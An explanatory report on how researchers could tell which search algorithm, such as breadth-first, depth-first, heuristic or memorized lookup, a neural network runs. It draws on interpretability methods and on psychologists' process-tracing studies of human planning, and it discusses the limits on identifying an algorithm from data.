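# How to tell which search algorithm a neural network runs

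## Search algorithms and where a neural network could run one

A search algorithm finds a route from a starting state to a goal by generating candidate states, checking them against the goal, and using the result to choose what to try next. A state might be a square in a maze, a position on a chessboard, or a half-finished proof. Reading an ordinary program's code is an easy way to find out which search algorithm it runs, but a neural network has no such code. Training adjusts its millions or billions of numerical weights until it gives the right answers. A network that then solves mazes may be searching in any of several ways, or recalling answers without searching.

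Researchers want to know which search algorithm a network runs, partly out of scientific curiosity and partly because they are concerned about learned optimization, in which a trained network itself searches for whatever scores well on some internal objective. In *Position*, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) argued that the field had neglected such questions while it pursued performance through scale. They proposed starting with path-finding on graphs, because computer science already has many well-understood algorithms for it, and researchers can compare the network against each one.

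### Five strategies on one small graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In the graph below, every edge runs downwards, the search starts at S, and G is the goal.

```
          S
        /   \
       A     B
      / \   / \
     C   D E   G
```

Most search algorithms share the basic structure given in pseudocode in *A Generic Searching Algorithm*, part of artint.info's online AI textbook. The algorithm keeps a frontier of states it has found but not yet expanded. It removes one state from the frontier and stops if that state is the goal. Otherwise, it expands the state by adding its successors to the frontier, then repeats the process. The search strategy is the rule for choosing which state to remove next.

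Breadth-first search (BFS) takes the state that has been on the frontier longest. Expanding S puts A and B on the frontier, and expanding A adds C and D behind B. So B is next, and the full order is S, A, B, C, D, E, G. Depth-first search (DFS) takes the most recently added state instead. C and D go on top of B, so the algorithm visits everything below A before it returns to B. With successors in alphabetical order, DFS visits S, A, C, D, B, E, G, which first differs from the BFS order at the third visit.

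BFS and DFS also differ in how much they have to store, which matters for a network with limited room in its activations. artint.info's *Uninformed Search Strategies* gives bounds for a graph where every node has b successors. When BFS is about to expand a path of n edges, its frontier holds at least bⁿ⁻¹ paths. At the same depth, the DFS frontier holds at most n(b − 1) paths besides the current one. With two successors per node and a path of ten edges, BFS holds at least 512 paths, while DFS holds at most 10 besides the current one.

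Neither algorithm uses the goal's location to choose which state to visit next. Heuristic search does, through an estimate of how far each state is from the goal. Suppose the estimates are 2 for A, 1 for B, 3 for C and D, 1 for E and 0 for G. Greedy best-first search always takes the state with the lowest estimate, so it visits S, B, G and never visits A. A\*, as defined in artint.info's *Informed (Heuristic) Search*, ranks each path by the cost so far plus the estimated cost remaining. If every edge costs 1, B scores 1 + 1 = 2 and A scores 3, so A\* visits B first. G then scores 2 + 0 = 2 and E scores 3, so the order is again S, B, G.

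Backward chaining starts at the goal and finds the nodes that lead to it. Only B leads to G and only S leads to B, so the algorithm visits G, B, S and reverses that order to get a path. Backward chaining is a choice of direction, and a backward search can be either breadth-first or depth-first. On this graph, both would visit the nodes in the same order because no node has more than one predecessor.

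The remaining possibility is a memorized strategy, in which the network recalls an answer from training or uses a learned rule to turn an input into a move, without comparing candidates when the problem arrives. artint.info's *Search Refinements* describes a similar strategy, called a policy, which stores an instruction for every node, such as "at S go to B" and "at B go to G". Building this table requires a search backwards from the goal, but following it requires no search. Each new goal needs a new table, because the old instructions would still lead to G if the goal moved to D.

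A system that stores each node's exact distance to the goal and compares the neighbours' distances before every move is a borderline case, since it compares a few candidates but is hardly a search in the usual sense. A memorized strategy in a neural network also doesn't have to be a literal table. One of Eberle and colleagues' hypotheses is "amortized inference", in which training compresses frequently used reasoning into a single learned function. Such a function might well work on mazes that were not in its training data.

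| Strategy | Order of visits | Path returned |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | S, A, B, C, D, E, G | S-B-G |
| Depth-first search, alphabetical | S, A, C, D, B, E, G | S-B-G |
| Heuristic search, with the estimates above | S, B, G | S-B-G |
| Backward chaining | G, B, S | S-B-G |
| Memorized strategy | none | S-B-G |

All five return the same path because the graph contains only one route to G, so a correct answer here doesn't show which method produced it. Paths can differ on other graphs. On the delivery-robot map that artint.info uses for its examples, BFS goes from A to G through C and J, alphabetical DFS goes through B, F, D and H, and A\*, the only one of the three that considers edge costs, goes through D and H.

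The order of visits is better evidence than the path, but it depends on conventions that an outside observer may not know. DFS in reverse alphabetical order visits S, B, G, as a well-informed heuristic search does. Greedy search with the same estimate for every node, breaking ties alphabetically, visits nodes in the same order as BFS. The visits also depend on when the algorithm tests for the goal. The artint.info algorithm tests a state when it comes off the frontier, but a version of BFS that tested each state on discovery would stop while expanding B and never visit C, D or E.

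### What a transformer computes

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, reads and writes tokens, which can be words, fragments of words or, in many graph experiments, single node names. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) present a graph as a list of edges, with three tokens per edge (source, target and an edge marker), followed by the goal, a marker that opens the reasoning, and the start node. The input also begins with a marker, so the example graph takes 22 tokens in total.

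The network turns each token into a list of numbers, its activations, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention lets each position collect information from other positions, in language models only from earlier ones. It scores how relevant each of them is and adds up their contents, weighted by the scores. The layer then adds the result to what the position already held. In Ma and Sojoudi's stripped-down transformer the whole layer fits on one line:

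Xˡ⁺¹ = Xˡ + σ(Attention(Xˡ))

Here Xˡ is the activations of all positions entering layer l, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. In full-size models, each layer also has a computation that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the network converts the activations at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

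The network's fixed number of layers matters most for search. Llama-3.1-8B, one of two language models that Eberle and colleagues examined, has 32 layers and runs through them once for each new token, however hard the maze is. A longer prompt adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers. A search that needs many sequential steps must therefore fit within that depth or continue over further tokens.

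### Three places where a search could happen

A network could run a search across its layers, within the single pass that produces one token. In the simplest version, which Eberle and colleagues state as a hypothesis to test, each layer performs one search step, perhaps evaluating several edges at once. On the example graph, a breadth-first search of this kind might mark A and B in one layer and C, D, E and G in the next. It would process A and B together, so it would visit neither before the other.

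A network can also look more steps ahead than it has layers. Ma and Sojoudi proved that for every k from 3 upwards, some transformer with k layers can carry out a depth-first policy that looks 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead, because each added layer doubles the distance over which the network can determine what is reachable. Six layers give 9 steps and ten layers give 129. A researcher who expected one visited node per layer could fail to recognise such a computation.

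Second, the search could run across written tokens. The network writes down a node, reads it back as part of its input, and selects the next node, so the text serves as its memory. In Ma and Sojoudi's format, which records each return to a parent node, DFS on the example graph produces A, C, A, D, A, S, B, E, B, G. A complete traversal would take two more tokens to get back to S, for a total of 12. This matches the 2(n − 1) steps that *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (2026) gives for a tree of n nodes.

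Ma and Sojoudi proved that two layers can pick a child of the current node with a size (attention heads times width times numerical precision) that grows only slightly faster than the number of nodes N. A single layer needs a size that grows with N² on graphs with many edges. One layer has difficulty because picking a child takes two operations. The network first has to link each edge's target to its source, which the first layer does in their construction by copying the preceding token. Only then can it look up the edges that leave the current node.

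Transformers can run other search strategies too. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* also contains a two-layer construction for Dijkstra's algorithm, which visits nodes in order of their distance from the start. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) gives explicit weights for several search strategies. Given the past steps as tokens, the constructed transformer exactly reproduces the probabilities that the chosen strategy assigns to the next state. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, so knowing that a network is a transformer rules out almost none of the candidate algorithms. They don't show which weights training will find.

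A recurrent network is a third place where a search could run. At each step, it applies the same weights to a hidden state, a block of activations that it carries from one step to the next. Like a model that writes out its reasoning, it can take more steps on a harder problem. But its intermediate results are activations rather than text, so an observer has to decode them, as with the layers of a transformer.

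A network could combine these. Eberle and colleagues suggest that a language model may move its search into the written output, leaving the single pass free for other work. Conversely, a model that writes a direct route from S to B to G, with no dead ends, may have recalled the route or searched for it across its layers before writing anything.

### Probes, patching and ablation

Researchers mostly use three methods to look inside a neural network. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) discusses their strengths and weaknesses at length.

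A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some quantity from a network's activations, such as whether node D is currently on the frontier. A probe's success shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. A powerful enough probe may also have learned the task on its own.

Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another. For example, a researcher could copy an activation from a run where the prompt gives D as the goal into a run where it gives G. If the first move changes from B to A, that activation carries information that helps decide the move. Further experiments are needed to tell whether that information is the goal, the chosen branch or the outcome of a finished search.

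Ablation switches a component off by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. Using the average usually disturbs the network less. If the network can no longer find G, the component contributed to finding it. But the ablation may also have damaged functions other than the one being studied, and Davies and Khakzar point to cases where ablating randomly chosen parts had much the same effect as ablating carefully selected ones.

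### The level of the question

Cognitive scientists faced this problem long before transformers existed, and they still organise it with a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982. Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves, which here is finding a path from S to G. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedure the system uses to solve it. The implementation level concerns how a physical system, or in this case a set of weights and activations, carries out that procedure. BFS and DFS solve the same problem on the example graph and could run on the same hardware, so they differ only at the algorithmic level, which is the level this report is about.

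*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) sorts the available methods by the same scheme. It assigns error patterns and similarity judgments, which psychologists have traditionally used as evidence, to the algorithmic level. It assigns activation patching to the implementation level, along with neuroscientists' recordings from single cells. This division is useful but not rigid. For example, finding the attention heads that affect a move is a result about implementation, but it becomes evidence about the algorithm once DFS and BFS imply different behavior for those heads.

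Marr's scheme can also yield an uninformative answer. Davies and Khakzar note that one can always call the activations the representations and the pass through the layers the algorithm, which is true of every network. The claim that a transformer runs DFS is more specific and easier to get wrong. It means that an identifiable part of the transformer's activations or text represents the current path and the untried branches, and that on the example graph this part moves from C to D before moving to B.

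## How psychologists trace human planning

Psychologists have the same problem with people, because a correct route doesn't show whether someone searched for it or remembered it. They therefore use process tracing, in which they record what a person says, clicks on or looks at before answering, and ask which strategy would have produced that behavior.

### Thinking aloud

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who also wrote some of the first AI programs, set out the classic form of the method in their 1972 book *Human Problem Solving*. They treated problem solving as a search through states, with operators that turn one state into another. Anderson (1993) explains that a "state" can mean either the situation in the world or a person's internal coding of it. Newell and Simon typically meant the internal coding. A person can therefore search a maze mentally without moving, so the researcher has to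 get them to say what they are thinking.

The participant says whatever comes to mind while working. The researcher then cuts the transcript into short phrases and codes each one as a state or an operator. Suppose someone looking at the example graph says: "Try A. C is no good. D is no good. Back to the start, then B, and there's G." The researcher records moves from S to A and from A to C, a return to A, a move to D, a return to S, and then moves to B and G. The researcher has to infer the return from C to A, since the participant never mentioned it.

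Newell and Simon drew such records as problem behavior graphs. They placed each new state to the right of the previous one, and when the person returned to an earlier state, they drew that state again underneath. Reading to the right and then down gives the order of events. This speaker finishes everything below A before trying B, as DFS does. Someone searching breadth-first would have mentioned B before C.

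Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, worked out when researchers can trust this kind of speech. In their model, people can report only what passes through short-term memory, a small store for whatever they are attending to. People should therefore talk while they work, before its contents change, and voice only thoughts they are already having. Putting a mental picture into words may slow them down a little, but it shouldn't change the steps they take. Explaining their reasons might change those steps, because it makes them attend to information they would otherwise ignore.

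Leading questions also weaken the evidence. A person can answer yes to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" without remembering anything, whereas someone who mentions X unprompted probably had it in mind. Recollections are weaker evidence than live speech because people fill gaps in their memory with general ideas about how the task should be done. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that speech recorded during a decision contained more usable segments than later recollections and revealed more about the intermediate steps.

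In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the largest test of whether talking changes thinking. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Another 60 people played without being asked to talk. On the same problems, the talkers solved 49% and the control group 53%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The talkers took 125 seconds on average, about seven seconds longer than the control group. Both groups found much the same problems hard. An earlier meta-analysis of 94 studies, which they cite, also found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behavior. These results are reassuring, but two groups could find the same problems hard and still try their steps in a different order.

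Having to code transcripts by hand used to limit such studies to a few participants. Wurgaft and colleagues' human coders needed more than eight hours for 50 trials, while a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, coded all 4,947 usable trials in under two hours. Agreement was somewhat lower between the model and the human coders than between the human coders themselves. For each transcript, the model wrote a program that built a graph, in which the nodes are the numbers still available and the edges are arithmetic operations. A remark such as "Can I make 12?" became an edge running backwards from the goal, so the graphs could also represent backward chaining. People rarely worked backwards, setting subgoals in only 9% of trials, but those who set exactly one solved the problem more often than those who set none (65% against 53%).

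The graph format treats every player as searching. It has no way to record a remark like "There has to be some multiplication here", and a player who recognised the answer at once would get a graph with one short path. The coded graphs can help a researcher compare search orders, but they cannot show that the players were searching.

Speech also leaves out some of a person's thinking. Ericsson and Simon compare a practised skill to a compiled computer program, which runs faster but no longer exposes its intermediate results. An adult can report the partial products when multiplying 17 by 45, but only the answer when adding 3 and 4. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiment, participants said nothing relevant to the task in 1,240 of the 6,400 trials, even though software prompted them when they fell silent.

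Some planning may be too fast to describe aloud. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, review brain recordings in which simulated steps occur 40 to 200 milliseconds apart, alongside a slower process that takes about 800 milliseconds per state. Ericsson and Simon expected short-term memory to register steps lasting a second or two. The review also describes a 1946 experiment in which the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to narrate their thoughts while choosing a move. De Groot concluded that strong players search shallowly and then repeat the search more deeply, but the narrations showed no difference between stronger and weaker players.

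Ericsson and Simon handled such gaps by treating speech as data that a theory has to explain, like a response time, rather than as a direct view of the mind. On this approach, an unprompted remark about node D is good evidence that the person considered D, but they may also have considered nodes they didn't mention.

### Paying to look

Psychologists can also hide the information a planner needs and record each request for it. The original program for this, Mouselab, hid the features of options such as apartments until the participant clicked on them. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* (Jain, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) describes Mouselab-MDP, a version for decisions that take several steps. MDP stands for Markov decision process, a mathematical description of tasks in which each action determines a reward and the next state.

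In their main task, the participant sees 12 circles in three arms that lead left, up and right from a starting point. Each arm has one circle at the first step, one at the second and a choice of two at the third, which makes six possible paths. Every circle hides a gain or loss of up to $48. Clicking on a circle costs $1 and reveals its amount without collecting it. The participant clicks as often as they like, or not at all, and then moves a spider along one path with the arrow keys. Their score is the total on that path minus the click fees.

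Jain and colleagues treat each click as one planning operation, the visible equivalent of imagining what would happen at that location. The order of clicks corresponds to the order of visits in a search. BFS opens the three nearest circles, then the three behind them, then the six at the ends. DFS opens every circle in one arm before starting another.

Some clicks distinguish strategies better than others. Suppose the first circle on the left arm hides a loss. DFS continues down the left arm anyway, but best-first search switches to another arm, because unopened circles are worth zero on average and the left arm is now below that. If the first circle hides a gain instead, both strategies continue down the left arm, so the second click doesn't distinguish them.

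Charging for information may change how people plan. When Lohse and Johnson compared the original Mouselab with eye-tracking in 1996, they found that Mouselab users acquired less information, and in a somewhat different order. Jain and colleagues think similar differences are likely in their own task, but say researchers can still compare conditions if the effect of interest would go in the same direction with cheaper information. They also suggest that clicking may resemble everyday planning more closely than looking does, because imagining an outcome takes effort too. These are fair answers for a study of learning or feedback, but they help less in determining whether people search breadth-first, because the fee may change the order of inspection.

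Clicks also show what people looked up, but not how they used it. *Methodological issues in judgment and decision-making research* recommends computer tracing for studying which information people acquire, and speech for studying how they use it. Combining the two methods has a drawback, because people who had to search on the computer voiced fewer evaluations. Practice with the computer beforehand may remove this effect.

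### From clicks to a strategy

People rarely follow a strategy perfectly, so Jain and colleagues needed a way to infer one from imperfect clicks. They first compiled a list of strategies by hand, going through the click sequences from an experiment with the 12-circle web and adding a new strategy whenever a sequence fitted none on the list. They counted sequences without any pattern as random clicking. The final list has 79 strategies, including versions of BFS, DFS and best-first search, strategies that inspect the ends first and then work backwards, and a strategy of not planning. A clustering algorithm grouped the strategies into 13 types by how similar their clicks were.

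Each strategy then becomes a set of preferences. Jain and colleagues describe every possible click by 51 features, such as how many steps ahead it looks, and give each strategy S a weight for each feature. The probability of a sequence of clicks under strategy S is

P(clicks | S) = ∏ᵢ [ exp(w_S · f(cᵢ, bᵢ) / τ) / Σ_c exp(w_S · f(c, bᵢ) / τ) ]

Here cᵢ is the i-th click, or the decision to stop clicking, and bᵢ is what the participant has uncovered so far. The product w_S · f adds up the weighted features into a score, and the denominator sums over all clicks available at that moment.

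The number τ controls how often a strategy makes errors. If a strategy scores one option 2 and the only other option 0, it chooses the better option with probability 0.98 when τ is 0.5, 0.88 when τ is 1, and 0.73 when τ is 2. Every click is possible under every strategy, so no single click can rule a strategy out, but evidence accumulates over the sequence. If one strategy gives each of three clicks a probability of 0.6 and another gives each 0.1, the three clicks together favor the first strategy by 216 to 1.

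The method also uses the neighboring trials. It assumes that a person uses one strategy per trial, keeps it for the next trial with probability p, and otherwise switches to any of the other 78 with equal probability. This is a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen sequence of strategies generates the visible clicks. A standard algorithm finds the most probable sequence. If p is 0.8, for example, then before the clicks are considered, staying is about 312 times as probable as switching to one particular alternative. The method might therefore not detect a change even when the clicks favor another strategy by 216 to 1.

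Jain and colleagues tested the method on 2,500 simulated participants, each with 31 trials. It identified the true strategy on 80% of trials and the true type of strategy on 92%. The simulated clicks were at least as variable as real ones, so this was a serious test of whether the method could distinguish the 79 strategies. But every simulated participant used one of those strategies, and real people may use others.

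The method also picks up expected changes in how people plan, though this is less direct evidence that it works. When the largest gains and losses lay at the ends of the web, people most often checked the ends for the best possible outcome, doing so on 45% of trials. When the largest amounts lay nearest the start, they almost never did this. They mostly inspected the nearest circles, and on about a third of trials they used something like best-first search. In another experiment, feedback on each click raised use of the best strategy from 31% to 58% of trials. The results also suggest that no single algorithm describes how a person plans, since the same person may search differently when the rewards move.

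If someone uses a strategy that is not on Jain and colleagues' list, the method assigns the clicks to whichever listed strategy fits best, perhaps random clicking. In *Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies*, Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder (2023) tried to find strategies without listing them by hand. Their program imitates people's clicks with logical formulas and translates the formulas into English. It found four strategies, which covered about half of the relevant cases, and its descriptions were about as understandable as those written by people. The program still needs a dictionary of basic concepts to build the formulas from, so its results still depend on the researchers' assumptions about which concepts to include.

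### Inferring a search tree from moves

Most studies of planning don't rely on clicks or speech. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, the main method is to fit a computational model to people's choices and see how well it predicts them, and the dominant kind of model is tree search. The most thoroughly tested example is in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023). Participants played four-in-a-row, a relative of tic-tac-toe on a 4-by-9 board. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, so nobody can search it exhaustively.

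Their model is a form of best-first search. It scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row with a gap, and taking a weighted sum of the counts. Suppose black has two candidate moves with scores of 2.3 and 1.8. The model first searches white's replies to the 2.3 move. If white's best reply leaves black with a score of 0.3, that becomes the move's new score, and the model searches the 1.8 move next. It keeps extending the line with the best moves found so far for both players and discards branches with low scores. To reproduce human mistakes, it adds noise to the scores and randomly leaves out some patterns.

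The researchers can't observe this tree, so they fit the model to a participant's moves by adjusting the pattern weights, the noise, the rate of overlooked patterns, the pruning threshold and the size of the tree. They then test it on moves they held back. For 40 players, it predicted 41% of these moves exactly, far more than choosing an empty square at random. They also compared it with 22 alternative models and found that predicting people's moves required pattern-based scores, tree search and lapses of attention. They chose best-first search as a simple representative of the models that had these parts, so the comparison is much better evidence that people search a tree than that they search it in best-first order.

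Response times and eye movements, which were not used to fit the model, provided further checks. With a rule for stopping early added, the model's tree size on each move correlated with how long the player took (0.35 on average). In a separate eye-tracking experiment with ten players, the squares the model visited during its search correlated with the squares the player looked at (0.54). Both correlations are moderate, but there would be no particular reason to expect them from a model that only imitated the final moves. The estimated planning depth also rose when players had 20 seconds per move instead of 5, as it should if it measures how much they compute.

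The depth estimates need more caution. The model fits best with a depth of four to six moves, which is more than players say they plan and more than earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that the model often keeps searching after its decision has settled, while people stop sooner. The early-stopping rule lowers the estimates, but the moves alone can't determine its threshold. Their main finding, that players plan more deeply as they gain experience, held for a range of thresholds and also appeared among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game. Other researchers have since fitted the model to the moves of language models.

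People who are new to a game seem to plan much less. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, had 302 people play games they had almost certainly never seen, such as variants where completing a line loses. They compared a model that looks one step ahead with a version of the four-in-a-row model that searches about five steps deep. The one-step model best described people's moves in 37 of 41 games, though deeper search did about as well near the end of a game. The deeper model also used more sophisticated scores, so this comparison doesn't isolate depth. But in a separate experiment, people judged how fair a game would be before playing it, and increasing only the search depth worsened the fit to their judgments.

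A one-step model like this is close to the borderline case of a system that compares how far each neighbouring state is from the goal before each move. It needs no frontier, and the distinction between breadth-first and depth-first search hardly applies. People may therefore go from almost no search to fairly deep search as they learn the same game.

Kuperwajs and colleagues also describe the difficulty of telling whether people are searching at all. Psychologists have long used a "two-step task", in which a first choice usually leads to one pair of options and occasionally to another. A second choice, from that pair, may earn a reward. Suppose the first choice leads to the unusual pair and the person wins. Someone planning with a model of the task should now switch their first choice, because the other option usually leads to the winning pair, while someone who just repeats rewarded actions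 should make the same first choice again. People do some of each, which looked like evidence for a mixture of planning and habit. Later researchers argued that more sophisticated forms of habit learning can produce the same choices as planning, and that a planner with mistaken assumptions about the task can appear to act from habit.

The successor representation is another alternative to tree search. It stores how often each state tends to follow the current one. Multiplying these frequencies by the rewards gives the value of a move without simulating any path, and the values change as soon as the rewards do. If an experimenter moved the reward and the person adapted, the experimenter could easily mistake this stored summary for a search. Researchers could make the same mistake when they move the goal in a maze and a neural network still finds it.

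### Counterparts in a neural network

Networks are easier to study than people in some ways. A person can solve a maze for the first time only once, but a researcher can run the same network on it a thousand times and change one activation between runs. The psychologists' measures are harder to apply to networks, because each has only a rough counterpart there, and each counterpart differs from the original measure in a different way.

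| Human measure | Nearest counterpart | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Speech while solving | Reasoning trace | Speech mostly reports thoughts that a person would have had anyway. A language model's text can be part of the search itself. It can also leave out whatever the model computed across its layers. |
| Clicks that cost $1 | Paid requests for information, such as a tool call that reveals one node for a fee | A fee matters to a network only if its training or instructions make it matter. One click may stand for one planning operation in a person, but a network can process many revealed nodes in a single pass. |
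| Eye fixations | Attention weights | Eyes rest on one place at a time, in an order that researchers can record. Attention heads read many positions at once, and a position in a later layer may hold information copied from elsewhere. A large weight also doesn't show that the information affected the answer. |
| Response time | Number of tokens written, or number of recurrent steps | With a fixed number of layers, a harder problem takes a transformer no longer unless it writes more tokens, and extra tokens may be repetition or padding. The experimenter often fixes the number of recurrent steps in advance. |

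## Limits on identifying an algorithm from data

More than one mechanism can produce any given finite record, such as a set of clicks, transcripts or token counts. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the available data could distinguish it from the alternatives. Whether a search algorithm is identifiable depends on what the researcher can record and which alternatives they can rule out in advance.

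### Lookup tables

Suppose a researcher gives a network 1,000 mazes and records each answer, the order of visits and the time taken. A table with 1,000 rows could store all of this and reproduce it without searching. A table could do the same for any search algorithm on any finite set of problems, and more detailed records would only require longer rows. To rule out memorization, the researcher has to assume something about the network's size, its training data or its behavior on new problems.

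A lookup table for search problems on even small graphs can be too large for a network to store. Seven labelled nodes allow 42 directed edges, each present or absent, which makes 2⁴² graphs. With 42 choices of start and goal, that gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ problems. A language model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each can store about 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits. Even with one bit per problem, recording only whether a path exists, a table of that size would cover less than 0.1% of the problems. A model that answers nearly all of a large random sample correctly therefore can't be using a lookup table.

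The network could still be using a compressed lookup table. Renaming the nodes doesn't change a graph's structure, so a network that treated all 5,040 namings of a seven-node graph as the same graph would need fewer than 4 × 10¹⁰ rows, which would fit. This compression isn't enough for larger graphs, since graphs with 16 nodes have more than 10⁵⁸ different structures even when names are ignored. But a simple rule such as "move to the neighbour with the most edges" takes almost no space on a graph of any size, so we can't rule it out by size.

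Researchers who control the training data can make a stronger case. Ma and Sojoudi trained a two-layer transformer on a single graph shape, a short chain leading to a node with eight children, and reshuffled the 16 node names. They tested it on 64,325 positions from 300 random graphs with cycles and dead ends. With enough training, it made valid DFS moves at every position, which it couldn't have done by recalling stored training answers. However, they had set the first layer by hand and trained only the second layer's attention weights, so much of what the model needed for DFS was in place before training began.

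### Serial and parallel processing

Psychologists faced a related problem when they used response times to find out whether people process items one by one. In 1966, Saul Sternberg asked people whether a test item belonged to a short list they had just memorized. Response times rose linearly with the length of the list, and Sternberg concluded that people check the items serially. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, explains why this conclusion doesn't follow.

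Suppose checking an item takes 40 milliseconds on average, and the time already spent doesn't affect how much longer it will take (an exponential distribution). A serial system that checks every item takes 40, 80 and 120 milliseconds on average for one, two and three items. A parallel system that checks every item at once, each at full speed, takes 40, 60 and 73, because it finishes when the slowest check does. In the parallel system each extra item adds less time than the one before, so Sternberg's straight line was evidence against this kind of parallel system.

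Suppose the parallel system has a fixed capacity, which it divides equally among the unfinished items. It processes three items at a third of full speed each, and the first one finishes after 40 milliseconds on average. It then processes the other two at half speed, and one of them finishes after another 40 on average. The last takes 40 more at full speed, so the average total is again 120. Not just the average but the entire distribution of response times matches the serial system's, so collecting more response times from the same task wouldn't distinguish the two systems.

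Townsend showed in the early 1970s that serial and parallel models could each reproduce the other's relation between list length and response time. Later theorems extended the equivalence to wide classes of models. Serial and parallel systems still work differently, and Townsend stresses that only their mathematical descriptions coincide for a particular experiment. The same ambiguity arises with a maze-solving recurrent network whose number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the maze. The network may expand one square per step or update every square a little at each step.

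Other experiments can distinguish serial and parallel systems that mimic each other. In one design, every item on display is a target, and the participant can respond after finding any one of them. A standard serial system takes the same time however many targets there are, while most parallel systems get faster as targets are added, because the quickest item decides the response. The fixed-capacity system above is an exception, since its first item finishes after 40 milliseconds on average regardless of the number of targets. Townsend therefore says that the design detects all unlimited-capacity parallel models and many, but not all, limited-capacity ones.

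Another design interrupts processing to test how many items are partly processed. A serial system should have at most one such item at any moment, while a parallel system may have several. The experimenter can ask for a second guess about each item, or check whether people confuse several items with similar ones on the same trial. This design should transfer well to neural networks, where a researcher can stop after any layer and inspect the activations directly. However, it wouldn't distinguish a parallel system from a hybrid that switches rapidly between unfinished items.

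All such designs need assumptions, for example that people process items in the same way across conditions, and Townsend recommends using several designs. The results may also hold only for the kind of input tested. In the experiments Townsend reviews, people seemed to compare simple patterns in parallel and complex ones serially. A network could likewise use one method on small mazes and another on large ones.

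### Representations and the processes that use them

Another dispute of the 1970s was about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavior alone couldn't settle this. A theorist can't predict behavior from a representation without also specifying the processes that operate on it, so an experiment can only test the two together.

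Anderson's proof divides a theory into three processes. E encodes a stimulus as an internal state, T transforms one state into another, and D turns a state into a response. Take a rival theory with a different kind of state, and let f translate each original state into a rival one without merging any two, so that a computable inverse f⁻¹ translates back. The rival can then use these processes, applied from right to left:

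E\* = f E  T\* = f T f⁻¹  D\* = D f⁻¹

If T turns state x into state y, T\* turns f(x) into f(y). It first uses f⁻¹ to recover x, then applies T to produce y, and finally uses f to translate y into the rival's format. D\* then recovers y and gives the same response as D. The rival can also match the response times if it computes fast enough to fit the translations into the time the original theory allows for T.

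Anderson's example is an experiment in which people judged whether a tilted letter was normal or mirror-reversed. Under a picture theory, people could store the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares and rotate it in small steps. Under a propositional theory, they could store a description of the lines and change the stated angle in equally small steps. Both theories predict longer response times for more tilted letters, and the propositional version doesn't require translating the description into a grid and back.

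Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem didn't support Anderson's conclusion. Among other things, the paper rejected the assumption that an invertible function links the states of competing theories, and argued that different representations can produce qualitatively different performance. Herbert Simon made a related distinction, which Waszek (2022), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences*, traces to the same debate. Two representations can contain the same information but differ in how easily a system can use it. For example, if a list of edges is sorted by source, a system can quickly find where B leads but must scan the whole list to find what leads to B. If a network stored the graph this way, backward chaining would take more computation than forward search.

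Anderson accepted that efficiency and parsimony might narrow the choice of theory, and pointed out that refuting one theory also refutes all its equivalents. In his proof, the rival theory's steps match the original's, so a DFS over pictures becomes a DFS over propositions, not a BFS. The proof therefore gives no reason to think that DFS and BFS are indistinguishable to a researcher who can observe the steps.

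A representation still has to be tested together with a process. After either BFS or DFS expands S and A in the example graph, the frontier consists of B, C and D. Reading those three nodes from a network's activations with a probe therefore can't distinguish the two algorithms. The researcher also has to find out which node the network expands next, which is B for BFS and C for DFS.

### Several explanations inside one network

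Anderson thought that decisive physiological data could settle questions that behavior couldn't. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* goes further, arguing that processing times and verbal reports can't favor one computational model over another unless the model's states correspond to types of brain state. With neural networks, researchers can record every activation and look for such a correspondence, but they may find too many correspondences to identify a single algorithm.

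In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could enumerate the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Different combinations of logic gates can compute XOR. One tests for "x or y, but not both", and another for "x without y, or y without x". The researchers wanted to know which combination the network used, and where in the network.

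They first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR after the experimenter removes everything else, and found 85 perfect ones. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate whose values matched the neuron's activations. The average circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, giving more than 45,000 explanations altogether.

The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for each algorithm's variables in the network. To test a proposed location, they patched the activations there and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and the researchers found 159 ways of matching them to the network. This result matters most for identifying search algorithms, because it shows that two different algorithms can pass the same kind of intervention test.

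When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks in this size experiment had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had fewer spare neurons.

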